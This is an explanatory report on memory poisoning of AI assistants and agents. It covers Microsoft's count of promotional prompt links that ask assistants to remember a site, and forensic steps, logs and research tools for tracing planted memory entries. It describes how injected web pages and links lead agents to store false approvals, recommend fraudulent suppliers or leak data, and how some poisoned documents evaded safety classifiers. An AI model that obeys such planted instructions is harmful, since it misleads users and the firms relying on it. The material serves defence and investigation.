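Yesilyurt said the method was working, and published screenshots of visits to his site from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. The screenshots are weak evidence that the method changed any assistant's memory, because a visitor could have clicked the button, read the summary and followed its link back to the site in the same chat. Many of his sample buttons have prompts that don't mention memory, such as requests to adapt a recipe or turn a lesson into a study guide.

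He also wrote that nobody was using such buttons yet. Microsoft published its count a little over seven months later.

### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts (the post's introduction says "over 50") meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing and recipe sites. One company sold security products, and another had a domain name easily confused with that of a well-known website.

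These figures count attempts. An attempt could affect a purchase only if a user clicked the link, the assistant saved the entry, and the entry changed a later recommendation that the user then followed. Microsoft's post has much less evidence about these steps.

| Stage | Evidence in Microsoft's post |
|---|---|
| A company prepares a link that asks for a memory write | 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies |
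| Someone clicks the link | No count |
| The assistant saves the entry | Microsoft's own test; no count for real users |
| The entry changes a later recommendation | An invented example |
| The user acts on the recommendation | An invented example |

In the invented example, a finance director clicks a summary button and, weeks later, commits millions to a cloud supplier that the assistant recommends. The post gives no evidence that this has happened to anyone. Microsoft gives customers a query that finds these clicks, so it may have been able to count them, but it doesn't publish a figure.

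Microsoft believes the practice is already widespread. The variety of industries involved gives that some support, as does the free software that lets a company start with little effort. However, Microsoft doesn't report in its post how many addresses the researchers reviewed or how many people received each link, so readers can't calculate a rate. The count could also be too low, because the researchers would have seen the link behind a website's button only if somebody had also emailed it.

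Even the affected users would struggle to notice a biased answer. Search Engine Journal's article on the findings cites the research firm SparkToro, which reported that assistants' brand recommendations already vary across nearly every query. One odd recommendation is therefore poor evidence of poisoning. A researcher would have to ask the same question many times, with and without the suspect memory entry, and compare the answers.

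### Which assistants the companies targeted

Microsoft says it saw attempts against multiple assistants, and lists the link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. One real website in its screenshots had buttons for all five and for Google's AI search. The post doesn't break down the 50 prompts by assistant.

It also says that results varied between assistants and changed over time, as providers altered their memory features and added protections. Some press coverage omitted this. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) said the method "worked against" the listed assistants, which Microsoft had not claimed.

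Microsoft says it has added protections against prompt injection to Copilot and that "in multiple cases" it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. That suggests some of the links had worked on Copilot earlier. Microsoft doesn't say how many cases it retested, what share still worked, or what happened to entries that Copilot had saved before the change, which a new filter at the write step would not remove.

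Microsoft lists four protections: filters for known injection patterns, separation of user instructions from external content, user controls for viewing and deleting memories, and continuous monitoring. The filters seem most relevant here because these prompts contain an open instruction to remember something. Dash and colleagues would call such instructions explicit commands with a strong signal, which detectors catch more often than plausible facts. But people have good reasons to ask an assistant to remember a source they like, so a filter that blocked every such request would make the memory feature less useful.

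### How to find a planted entry

Users can review saved memories in the assistant's settings. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they are under the personalisation settings, where users can delete single entries or turn the feature off. Microsoft advises users to remove anything they don't remember creating, and to consider clearing the whole memory if they have clicked suspicious links. Checking for unfamiliar entries works best soon after the click, because few people will be sure six months later that they never called a particular website a good source.

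Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant why it recommended something and requesting references. The answer might mention the stored preference, but the model could also make a plausible case for the product without mentioning it, so a good explanation doesn't rule out a planted entry.

An administrator can search for the links instead. Microsoft published three queries that customers of its Defender security products can use to search email, Teams messages and clicks. All three look for web addresses that lead to an AI assistant and contain words about memory, trust or citation. The click query requires Safe Links, a feature that checks addresses when users open them.

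The queries cover one week as published and can go back 30 days at most, so they could miss a click made "weeks earlier", as in Microsoft's own example of the finance director. They also check only a fixed list of domains. Yesilyurt's post gives links for five services, and two of them, Grok and Google's AI search, open on x.com and google.com, which aren't on the list. He also recommends link shorteners for tracking clicks, and a shortened address doesn't show the prompt. An administrator would have to expand shortened links and add the missing domains.

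For buttons on websites, Microsoft recommends similar searches of web proxy logs, data from employees' devices and browser histories. Proxy logs help only if they record full web addresses, because the memory request comes after the domain name.

A match shows that somebody received or clicked a link. To learn whether the assistant saved anything, the administrator has to examine what it has stored for that user, which may be impossible if the user clicked while signed in to a personal account with another provider. If the enterprise can obtain the memory entry, this kind of poisoning is unusually easy to trace, because the link contains the full request, which investigators can compare with the stored text.

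### Marketing, manipulation or attack?

People who sell the method describe it as marketing. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* compares the buttons to those for sharing an article on social media, and calls the clicks "user-initiated shares". The comparison has some merit, since the user chooses to click and the request appears in her chat, where she can read it.

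But a social media site normally shows people a post before they publish it. The button's label mentioned only a summary, and a prepared request can run as soon as the page opens, so the user may see the part about memory only after the assistant has acted on it. *Boost AI Visibility with Social Sharing Buttons*, a guide from the marketing agency Cyberset, advises websites to make sure users know before they click that the button will ask the assistant to remember the site's domain. A button that followed this advice would be fairly ordinary marketing.

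Without that disclosure, "manipulation" seems the better word. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that gets onto a person's computer without clear consent and keeps showing advertisements. A planted memory entry is arguably harder to recognise than adware, because the advertising looks like advice from the user's assistant. This matters most for health and financial questions, and several of the prompts came from sites in those fields.

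The argument for calling it an attack is based on the technique. Microsoft classifies it under MITRE's entries for memory poisoning, prompt injection and malicious links, and a criminal could use the same kind of link to plant a false bank contact. Even an honest company's link can help criminals, because an assistant that learns to trust a whole website may also trust its comments and forum posts, which anyone can write.

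Microsoft stresses that every case involved a real business and none involved hackers or scammers. TechRadar's *If someone can inject instructions or spurious facts into your AI’s memory* called the practice a "fraud tactic" by "attackers". That goes further than the evidence, since Microsoft identified no victim and no loss. Search Engine Roundtable's word, "spammers", fits the evidence better.

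An enterprise purchasing team that relied on a planted preference has to review its decision, whether the supplier meant to deceive it or just installed a popular plugin. Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, accepts that the security concern is legitimate, especially where a biased recommendation could affect financial, legal or healthcare decisions.

### Whether criminals use memory poisoning

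No confirmed case of criminals using memory poisoning seems to be public. In November 2026, nine months after Microsoft's post, O'Flaherty described it as a technique researchers were warning about. MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code's memory, was a demonstration by Cisco researchers, and Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes it as already fixed.

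Microsoft's finding that all its cases came from real businesses adds little to this. Microsoft was counting promotional prompts, so it would have excluded a link that planted a false payment instruction. It also looked only at web addresses, where the request is in plain view. It would have missed instructions hidden in a document or the body of an email, which is how most of the researchers' attacks work.

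Criminals may have easier options than planting memories. An ordinary prompt injection can steal data the day it arrives, while a planted memory has to stay stored until the user asks about the right subject. A marketer can wait, because the link costs almost nothing and even a few extra recommendations are worth having.

Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, told Help Net Security that untrusted data becomes very hard to trace once an agent has mixed it with trusted data, because its influence looks like normal reasoning. Forcepoint considers memory poisoning harder to detect than ordinary prompt injection because a user can inspect a prompt more easily than a hidden memory. An enterprise that doesn't log memory writes might record the result of an attack as a model error or an employee's mistake. Some planted entries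 may also have had no effect yet because nobody has made the request that would activate them.

A rough calculation shows how much the lack of known cases is worth. If each incident has a probability $p$ of being recognised and made public, independently of the others, the chance of hearing about none of $n$ incidents is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 20 incidents had occurred, there would be a 36% chance that none had become public, so the lack of public cases would be weak evidence against their having occurred. With 200 incidents, the chance would be far below 1%. The lack of public cases is therefore some evidence that criminals do not use memory poisoning widely, but much weaker evidence that they do not use it at all. If few enterprises log memory writes, $p$ could be well under 5%, and even the first conclusion would be less certain.

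## Investigating a poisoned memory, step by step

An enterprise usually learns about a poisoned memory from its consequences, such as a payment to a fraudster, and can trace the cause only as far as the surviving records allow. In an invented example, a manufacturer's purchasing team uses an agent to choose suppliers. The team shares one memory store, and the provider that hosts it keeps memory entries for 365 days and session logs for 30.

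- Day 0: An employee asks the agent to compare valve suppliers. One of the web pages it reads belongs to a fraudster and claims that a certain supplier has passed the checks large manufacturers require. The agent saves a summary of the session that lists this supplier as approved.
- Day 20: A second employee asks for a shortlist for another factory. The agent retrieves the entry, includes the supplier, and saves a note that it has shortlisted it.
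- Day 45: A third employee needs valves urgently. The agent retrieves both entries and recommends the supplier, and she pays a deposit.
- Day 60: The valves haven't arrived and nobody answers the supplier's phone. The security team starts to investigate.

| Record | Created | Deleted | Available on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the session that read the fraudster's page | Day 0 | Day 30 | No |
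| Memory entry from that session | Day 0 | Day 365 | Yes |
| Log of the shortlist session | Day 20 | Day 50 | No |
| Memory entry about the shortlist | Day 20 | Day 385 | Yes |
| Log of the recommendation | Day 45 | Day 75 | Yes, for 15 more days |

The false entry will stay active for another ten months, but the record of its origin disappeared 15 days before the agent recommended the supplier. Even an investigation on day 45 would have been too late to find that record.

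To trace every entry that might still be active, the company would need logs that outlast the memory. An entry from day 0 could influence a purchase on day 364. If the company again took 15 days to notice, it would need a 379-day-old log. Cutting the memory's retention period to 30 days would not solve the problem, because the note from day 20 would still be active on day 45, after the log from day 0 had expired.

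### Six questions and the records that answer them

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the agent store? | The entry's exact text, identifier and date, with any earlier versions |
| What content caused the write? | A log that links the entry to a session, and that session's trace with the raw text of everything the agent read |
| When did the agent retrieve the entry? | A retrieval log with entry identifiers for every session |
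| What did the model see on day 45? | The full context of each model call, including the system prompt, and the model version |
| What did the agent do next? | Tool calls with their inputs and results, and the purchasing system's own records |
| Which other users, agents and entries did it affect? | The same records for other users and agents, and a record of which entries the agent derived from others |

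Published checklists are similar. *When an AI Agent Is the Suspect*, Wise's article for the security company Zenity, adds the model's settings and its output before any filtering. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting incidents that involve agents, treats memory separately from most other data. A version number is enough for a versioned source that the agent can't change, but investigators need a full copy of any memory the agent can write to.

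The investigator must also be able to link the records to one another. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) warns that an investigator can reach a correct conclusion about an agent's source even though the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose the supplier's bank details appear both in a memory entry and in the payment request from day 45. The agent might have taken them from the memory entry or from an email it read that morning. To tell which, the investigator needs identifiers that tie each piece of content to a particular step of a particular run. An export that contains all the text but omits these identifiers would not be enough.

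### With full traces in the company's hands

In the first version of the investigation, the company has copied every trace to its own storage since deploying the agent and keeps the copies for 400 days.

The team starts with the trace from day 45, which shows six memory entries in the model's context, two of them about the supplier. The write log links the older entry to a session on day 0, and the trace of that session contains the full text of the fraudster's page, which has since gone offline. The team compares the page with the entry and finds that the page claimed the supplier had passed certain checks, and the summarising model recorded this as an approval.

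A search for the entry's identifier finds 11 sessions in which the agent retrieved it. Most concerned other products and did not mention the supplier. The session on day 20 did mention the supplier, and it led to the second entry. The team can check this by comparing backups. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues similarly compared snapshots of the memory from before and after the attack session to distinguish the original poisoned entries from copies the agent wrote later.

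Finally, the tool calls show that the agent drafted an order, and the purchasing system shows that the employee approved it. The company can now warn the second factory, remove both entries, and give its bank the text of the page. The traces don't prove that the entries caused the recommendation, because the supplier had also quoted the lowest price and the agent might have chosen it anyway.

### With only an export and a support desk

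In the second version, the company has no traces of its own. The provider offers a support desk and an export of the current memory entries.

The export contains both entries, so the company knows what the agent stored. The older entry reads like a decision by the purchasing team and doesn't include the web address or session it came from. The company searches its web proxy's logs of the sites its computers visit, but the fraudster's page isn't there because the agent used the provider's servers to fetch it. The employee who made the request on day 0 doesn't remember which sites the agent used. The company therefore can't rule out internal fraud, in which somebody on the team told the agent to approve the supplier.

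The provider still has the log from day 45, but will delete it on day 75. If the support desk takes more than 15 days to pass the request to someone who can preserve the log, the company loses the last detailed record of the incident. If the provider answers in time and confirms that the agent retrieved both entries, the company still doesn't have the log itself and has to take the provider's word for it.

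The purchasing system and the company's email show what happened after the recommendation. For the earlier sessions, the company can only ask employees what they remember. It can still delete the two entries and block the supplier, which may be enough to prevent another loss. But it doesn't know whether the same page planted anything else, or how to stop the next attack.

### Eight obstacles

Logging is often off when the incident begins. Detailed logs take up storage and contain sensitive text, which are good reasons not to keep them by default, but a company that turns them on after day 60 won't have logs from day 0.

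Existing logs may also expire quickly. Andrea Fortuna, in *When the AI lies to its own logs*, writes that in many deployments relevant data expires within 7 to 30 days, while lawyers are still working out the incident's scope. He gives no data for this range. Wise repeats it and credits him, so the two articles are really one source. With a seven-day limit, even the log from day 45 would be deleted by day 52.

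An audit log may contain metadata without content. It might show that the agent wrote an entry at 10:14 on day 0 under a particular employee's account. That helps with the timing but points to the employee rather than the web page. The log may also omit retrievals altogether. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that some harnesses fetch memories themselves, without the agent calling a tool. A complete list of the agent's tool calls on day 45 might therefore not show that the agent had received the two entries.

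The agent may have overwritten or summarised the original entry. If it had updated the first entry on day 20 instead of adding a second, the export might show only the new text and the new date, and the team would look for the fraudster's page in the wrong session. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of OpenClaw, describes how an investigator can rebuild earlier versions of the agent's memory from its session transcripts, if they survive. OpenClaw keeps its memory mostly in text files, and the transcripts show what a file contained when the agent read or changed it.

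A summary can also hide its source. *MemLineage* (2026) studies cases in which a model turns untrusted content into an entry that the agent itself writes. A digital signature on such an entry would be valid but would contain no information about the web page behind it. *MemMark* (2026) addresses investigations that lack a trustworthy record of the original write. Its method uses a secret key to influence which update the memory system picks whenever several are acceptable, which leaves a hidden pattern in the memory itself. The pattern could help to attribute changes to a memory system, but it wouldn't supply the text of the fraudster's page.

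An employee who finds a false entry will naturally want to delete it, and may do so before telling anyone. In the second version of the incident, that would destroy the only surviving evidence of what happened on day 0.

The company can't check that an export is complete. If it receives 212 entries, it can't tell whether the store held 213. Logs have the same problem, and Fortuna warns that an attacker could instruct an agent with write access to its own logs to suppress or falsify them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record outside the system when the record is created. An investigator can later recompute the fingerprint to see whether anyone has altered the record. The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical incident rather than a test of a working system, and the method can't reveal a record that nobody fingerprinted.

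The chain of custody, the documented history of who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it, may be unclear. Suppose a support engineer searches the provider's logs, copies some rows into a spreadsheet and emails it to the company. The company can't show how the engineer chose the rows or whether any changed on the way. It should ask for the original file and its fingerprint, the search terms, the time of the search, and the name of the person who ran it.

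Finally, a customer can't see what happened to other customers. The fraudster's page was public, so other companies' agents may have saved the same claim. If the provider found a hundred almost identical entries, that would be strong evidence of an outside source and would help clear the purchasing team. The provider has good privacy reasons not to share those entries, but it could report how many customers had them without naming anyone.

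### What Amazon Bedrock can record

A customer of hosted memory can avoid the second version. Amazon Bedrock Agents, which Unit 42 used to build its travel assistant, can supply most of the records in the table of questions if the customer sets it up in time. According to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, the service is now called Bedrock Agents Classic and is closed to new customers, though existing customers can keep using it.

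| Record | What it contains | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Summaries of past sessions | Turn on memory and set a retention period of 1 to 365 days |
| Model invocation logs | Full requests and responses, with metadata | Turn on logging and choose a destination in the same account and region |
| Trace | Reasoning steps, tool use and memory interactions | Request it with each call to the agent and save it |
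| CloudTrail, AWS's audit log | Calls to the agent | Add a setting that records these calls |

The customer can read the stored summaries at any time. Each belongs to a session whose identifier the customer's application supplied, so the customer should be able to trace a suspicious summary to a session in the application's records. The export in the second version didn't link summaries to sessions. The summary still won't show which page the agent had read.

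The invocation logs are the most promising source for that. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that they are off by default and that the customer can send them to either of those storage services. Unit 42 describes the logs as recording every prompt and response. If that includes the call that produces the summary, one record would show the fraudster's page in the prompt and the false approval in the response. A customer should run a test session to confirm that this call is logged before relying on it.

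The trace probably wouldn't show that step. According to the training site DevPath, the trace arrives as part of the agent's response, and the application has to request it. Bedrock writes the summary after the agent has sent its last response. AWS can send the customer logs of failed summaries, but a poisoned summary doesn't count as a failure.

AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* classes ordinary calls to a model as management events, which CloudTrail logs by default, and calls to an agent as data events, which it logs only if the customer asks it to. An administrator who sees the model calls in the log could wrongly assume that the agent calls are there too. AWS treats all of the agent service's runtime operations as data events, so logging them should also help show who has read the stored memory.

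The investigator also needs the memory configuration. AWS's sample settings keep summaries for 30 days and set the maximum number of recent sessions to five. If the session limit controls how many summaries the agent receives, a summary could still be in the store without being in the model's context. Someone who looked only at the store might blame an entry that the model never received.

If the company had switched on all four sources before day 0 and kept the logs for 400 days, its investigation would be close to the first version. It would still depend on AWS to write the logs correctly. The company would also need to prepare if it moved to AgentCore, the newer service, because AWS leaves data events for AgentCore's gateway off by default too.

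### When poisoning looks like a faulty model

The steps so far assume the company knows to look at the memory. Suppose instead that it concludes the model just made a bad recommendation. It changes the system prompt or switches to another model but leaves the memory entries in place, and a month later the agent recommends the same supplier again.

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied this mistake in a simulated reporting system. One agent retrieved company policies from a shared store, a second summarised them, and a third wrote a report for executives. The attacker added one document, worded as a policy, to the 90 genuine documents in the store. The added document led the agents to include information they were supposed to leave out, such as customer numbers.

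The researchers tested 70 planted documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Of these, 65 increased the number of violations without setting off either of two safety classifiers, one of them trained on memory poisoning. In 59 of those 65 cases, the main model's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority.

Ahad and colleagues then took 64 cases with confirmed harm and applied three automated methods from Who&When, an earlier project on finding the cause of failures in systems with several agents. Memory poisoning was the actual cause in all 64 cases.

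| Method | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Narrow down the log by halves | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Examine the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The paper's abstract claims that "the attribution system" blamed the model in all 64 cases, but only one of the three methods did. Another was right half the time, and the third reached no conclusion. The study involved no human investigators, and its results show that these tools are unreliable for investigating memory poisoning, a weaker finding than the abstract suggests.

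The paper also argues mathematically that for any set of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, a badly behaved model with a clean memory could have produced the same logs, so nobody can tell the two apart by studying the model's behaviour. This is a fair warning to a company that would only test and retrain its model, but it doesn't apply to an investigator who can open the memory store and find out who uploaded each document. She could even have identified the document to check from the reasoning in those 59 cases, although she would still have needed its provenance to learn that the policy was false.

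That provenance is easy to lose. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, a defence that labels untrusted content but keeps the labels for only one session. In 101 of 110 tests, the label was gone when a later session retrieved the document.

The paper wrongly cites Microsoft's count as evidence that 31 organisations are stuck in a cycle of retraining while the poisoning continues. Microsoft was counting the companies that planted the recommendations.

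### Testing which entry was responsible

An investigator can test whether an entry caused the recommendation by repeating the task without it. Ahad and colleagues remove one entry at a time, starting with the one the agents retrieve most often, and run the system several times after each removal. The first entry whose removal stops the harm is the likely cause.

The method was tested on 25 attack scenarios, which reused eight planted documents across three models and so were not 25 separate attacks. In one scenario, the harm didn't recur even with the planted entry in place. The method found the entry in 21 of the other 24, while a rival tool that examined only the entries' content found none. The method produced no false positives in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

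Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, turn the same idea into a score. Let $y$ be the agent's original output and $y_{-m}$ its output when it repeats the task without entry $m$. The function $h$ is 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The influence of the entry is then

$$I(m) = h(y) - h(y_{-m})$$

An entry whose removal stops the harm scores 1. This works for a single poisoned entry, but the manufacturer has two. If the team removes the entry from day 0, the agent still has the note about the shortlist and recommends the supplier again, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Removing only the note also scores 0, so both entries look innocent until the team removes them together. With six retrieved entries, there are 63 possible combinations to remove, including the six single entries.

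Tan and colleagues partly address this with a second score, which rises when an entry contradicts others on similar subjects. They tested both scores against MINJA, the attack that uses ordinary queries, on a question-answering agent and the shopping agent RAP. The table shows MINJA's success rate before and after they removed the most suspicious entries.

| Agent and model | Before | Influence only | Contradictions only | Both scores |
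|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Question answering, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| RAP, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The combined results depend heavily on each score's weight. Tan and colleagues gave the influence score a weight of 0.6. At 0.4 or 0.8, the attack still succeeded in 19% to 40% of cases. The paper doesn't describe choosing the weight on one set of tasks and testing it on another, so the method may do worse on a new system.

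It also fails when too much of the memory is poisoned. The question-answering agent recovered when 20% of its entries were malicious, but at 25% the attack succeeded 40% to 70% of the time even after the clean-up. At that level, the false entries supported one another, and no single one stood out.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why an investigator shouldn't just pick the entry that looks most suspicious. In its example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One is oddly worded and closely matches the request, but is harmless. Another looks routine but contains the attacker's payment address, and the theft stops only when that memory is changed.

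Pan and colleagues have a model rewrite a memory to remove the harmful part, rather than deleting the whole memory. This keeps the useful information and avoids leaving an empty place in the context, which another memory might fill. They use the repeated runs to train a detector that estimates the risk of each memory without reruns. The detector may be useful for raising alarms, but the reruns are better evidence for an investigation.

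### Why a rerun may not reproduce the incident

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same context can produce a different recommendation the next time. By day 60, the agent will also have new memories, suppliers will have changed their prices, and the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model. According to the analysis of OpenClaw, changes in memory, files or tools can each change the outcome of an identical request.

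Pan and colleagues try to hold all of this constant. They restore the agent's state from just before the action and run it with and without the suspect memory, using the same model version, random seed, tool state and copy of the environment. A company that runs its own agent could save most of these in advance, but a customer of a hosted agent usually controls few of them. The rerun also needs simulated tools, because with real ones the agent might order the valves again.

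Repeated runs help with the randomness, but the way investigators count the results matters. Ahad's and Pan's teams both use majority votes. If the two false entries lead to the bad recommendation in 30% of runs, a majority vote over five runs would miss the effect about 84% of the time. It's better to compare the rates with and without the entries. If the agent recommends the supplier in 5% of runs without them, the company could expect about 12 bad recommendations in 40 runs with the entries and two in 40 without. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

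A rerun that goes well is therefore poor evidence that the memory was harmless. Even a clear difference shows only that the entries can cause the recommendation. To conclude that they did on day 45, the company also needs the original trace, which shows they were in the context.

### Preserve first, then clean up

The company has to stop the agent from doing more damage without destroying the evidence. It can suspend the agent, or turn off the agent's access to memory if the provider allows this without deleting the memory. An agent that keeps running may overwrite entries or add more copies of the poisoned one.

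The team should then copy the whole memory store, along with the system prompt, the settings and every surviving log, and record a hash of each file. It should also ask the provider in writing to preserve the log from day 45 and to state when that log will expire. No one should delete an entry until both steps are done. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues likewise test all the harmful events against the unmodified store before removing the suspicious entries, because an early deletion could change the results of later tests.

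Some quick fixes on Bedrock could destroy evidence. AWS deletes summaries older than the configured retention period, so an administrator who shortened it to 30 days to get rid of old memories could lose the summary from day 0. AWS also writes that invocation logs "are stored until the logging configuration is deleted", so removing that configuration during an investigation could delete the logs.

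Once the evidence is safe, the company can either delete the two entries or roll the memory back to a copy from before day 0. Deletion keeps everything else the agent has learned, but it works only if the team has found every derived entry. In three of the failed tests by Ahad and colleagues, the main model kept including patient identifiers after they had removed the planted document, because clinical vocabulary that had accumulated in the memory led to the same behavior.

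A rollback removes derived entries without anyone having to find them. Tan and colleagues suggest it for heavily poisoned memories, where removing individual entries no longer works. The manufacturer would lose 60 days of genuine memories, though it could restore those whose source it can verify. A rollback also needs a backup from before the poisoned write. In the second version of the incident, the company has no backup of its own, and it knows the date of the write only if the export includes a date and that date is when the entry was written.

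Neither method affects anything outside the memory store. The shortlist from day 20 may still be in the purchasing system. Unless the company corrects it there, the agent could read the supplier's name again and save a new entry.

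## Microsoft Copilot: what its audit logs record and miss

Microsoft publishes detailed advice on logging an agent's memory. It also hosts the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, so customers can compare the advice with the records they receive. Copilot's audit log covers conversations in some detail but has had no entries for memory.

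### What Microsoft recommends

In *Secure agentic AI systems*, Microsoft advises developers to log every creation, reading, change and deletion of a memory entry, with the identity, time, source and provenance. It also advises them to keep enough history for an investigation or a rollback, track where an entry has spread, and send the records to the enterprise's security monitoring system. As one measure of success, it suggests the percentage of memory operations logged with full provenance.

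With records like these, the manufacturer that paid a deposit to a fraudster could have used the creation record to trace the false entry to the fraudster's page, and the read records to identify every session that received the entry.

The guidance includes an example built from Microsoft's own products:

1. Copilot interactions that use memory send audit events to Purview, Microsoft's compliance and auditing service. Each event includes the identity, the provenance and the type of operation.
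2. Before an entry goes into the agent's context, a filter called Prompt Shields checks it for attacks.
3. Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring service, collects the memory records and correlates them with other security signals, so that analysts can detect poisoning across sessions.

### What Copilot records about its own memory

While Copilot's memory feature was in preview, Microsoft wrote in a set of answers for administrators that "Memory and personalization actions don't generate audit log entries in Purview." This contradicts the first step. Sentinel therefore can't get memory events from Purview, and Copilot's memory would score 0% there on Microsoft's suggested measure.

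The two pages may describe different things. A chat in which Copilot saves a memory still creates an ordinary audit record, and the example may be a design for developers to copy. But a customer who read only the guidance could easily assume Copilot already works as the example describes.

Copilot's memory is on by default and doesn't require a Copilot licence. Administrators can turn it off but can't restrict what Copilot saves. Copilot stores the entries in a hidden folder in each user's Exchange mailbox. Saved memories stay there until someone deletes them, even if the user has deleted the chat they came from. Copilot also infers details from the user's chat history, and may later update or discard them. An inferred detail could therefore influence a purchase and be discarded before anyone investigates.

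Investigators can export both kinds of memory with eDiscovery, Purview's tool for collecting evidence. Copilot stores memories as contacts, so the search also returns the user's address book, and the investigator has to pick out the folder named CopilotMemory. The search doesn't cover the custom instructions that users write to tell Copilot how to respond, and only the user can export those.

The company has to export Copilot memories quickly, because an employee could delete the poisoned entry even after a legal hold is in place, and the company would lose it. A legal hold on a mailbox usually preserves its contents even if the user deletes them, but it doesn't preserve Copilot memories, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a post on Microsoft's security blog by davidrobbins (2026). Purview's retention policies didn't cover them either.

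Microsoft's *RM569612* (2026), a roadmap entry from 21 August, describes a retention feature that would preserve earlier versions of memory entries for investigations. Microsoft listed the feature as in development, with release planned for September 2026. It would help investigators see what an entry contained before Copilot changed it. The roadmap entry doesn't mention a log of when Copilot retrieved a memory. Microsoft also planned to extend memory based on chat history to all Copilot Chat users between mid-September and late October, according to its *MC1158329* (2025), a customer notice it last updated on 1 September 2026.

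Copilot can also form memories from a user's emails, chats and meetings, according to *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a Microsoft notice that the IT company itelio reposted. Each of these memories links to its sources, which helps investigators trace where it came from. Copilot keeps the memory only while the source is available, so if someone deletes a fraudulent email, the investigator may lose both the email and the memory based on it.

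### What an audit record of a chat contains

Purview creates a record each time a user interacts with Copilot. Microsoft's list of fields includes the user, the time, the application, and the model's name and version. The record also identifies the files, emails and other resources that Copilot used, and flags any in which Microsoft detected an indirect prompt injection. Another flag marks a suspected jailbreak, an attempt by the user to get around the model's restrictions.

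The record identifies the prompt and the response by number but doesn't contain their text, which is in the user's mailbox. Investigators can read it through eDiscovery or another Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) for AI. One Microsoft page describes prompts and responses as "captured in the unified audit log", but several others make clear that the log holds only the event.

| Evidence | Where it is | Includes the text | How long it lasts |
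|---|---|---|---|
| Audit record of a chat | Purview | No | 180 days by default |
| Prompts and responses | User's mailbox | Yes | Depends on the company's retention policy and the user's deletions |
| Saved memories | User's mailbox | Yes | Until someone deletes them |
| Details inferred from chats | User's mailbox | Yes | Until Copilot changes or discards them |
| Log of memory writes and retrievals | Not available in Purview | n/a | n/a |

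Under these retention periods, a memory can outlast the records of how it was saved. Suppose Copilot saves a false supplier preference on 1 March. If the company deletes chats after 90 days, the conversation's text disappears at the end of May. The audit record disappears on 28 August. The preference stays in the mailbox and can still influence Copilot the following year.

Copilot's audit records expire after 180 days unless an administrator creates a policy that keeps them longer, up to a maximum of ten years. This is true even with the more expensive licence for Audit (Premium), because its one-year default covers only records from Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra, Microsoft's identity service. The standard period was 90 days until Microsoft began extending it in October 2023.

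### Following Microsoft's investigation guide

In June 2026 Microsoft published *See What Happened*, a guide for investigators that sets out a sequence of scope, context and signal (Microsoft, 2026). The investigator first establishes who used Copilot and when, then looks at which data it accessed, and only then assesses any alerts.

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to summarise an email from someone claiming to be a supplier, and Copilot saves a false bank contact to its memory. Months later, the company discovers the false entry. The investigator searches the employee's audit records, finds the chats that used emails from that sender, and retrieves their text with eDiscovery. If one email contains the bank contact, it is probably the source.

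The investigator still has to infer the link between the email and the memory, because no audit record connects the memory entry to the chat that produced it. If the employee discussed the same supplier in five chats, the investigator may not be able to tell which one produced the entry. The injection flag may not help either, since the email only has to contain a plausible claim. The log also doesn't record which later chats received the false contact, so the investigator has to look for its effects in Copilot's answers.

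According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, the guide treats a jailbreak flag as a possible sign of an attack rather than proof of one. It suggests investigating users with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but warns that heavy users and automated workflows can also produce that many.

Web pages may be harder to trace than emails. An audit record shows whether Copilot searched the web, but it may not include the address of each page, since Microsoft's examples of logged resource addresses are files and SharePoint sites. A company can check by running a test search.

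Microsoft includes basic Copilot auditing in its standard service and charges separately for records from other companies' AI applications. According to TechInformed, the guide's full method also requires licenses for Purview, two Defender products and Sentinel. An administrator must connect these products, and the investigator needs special permissions to search mailboxes.

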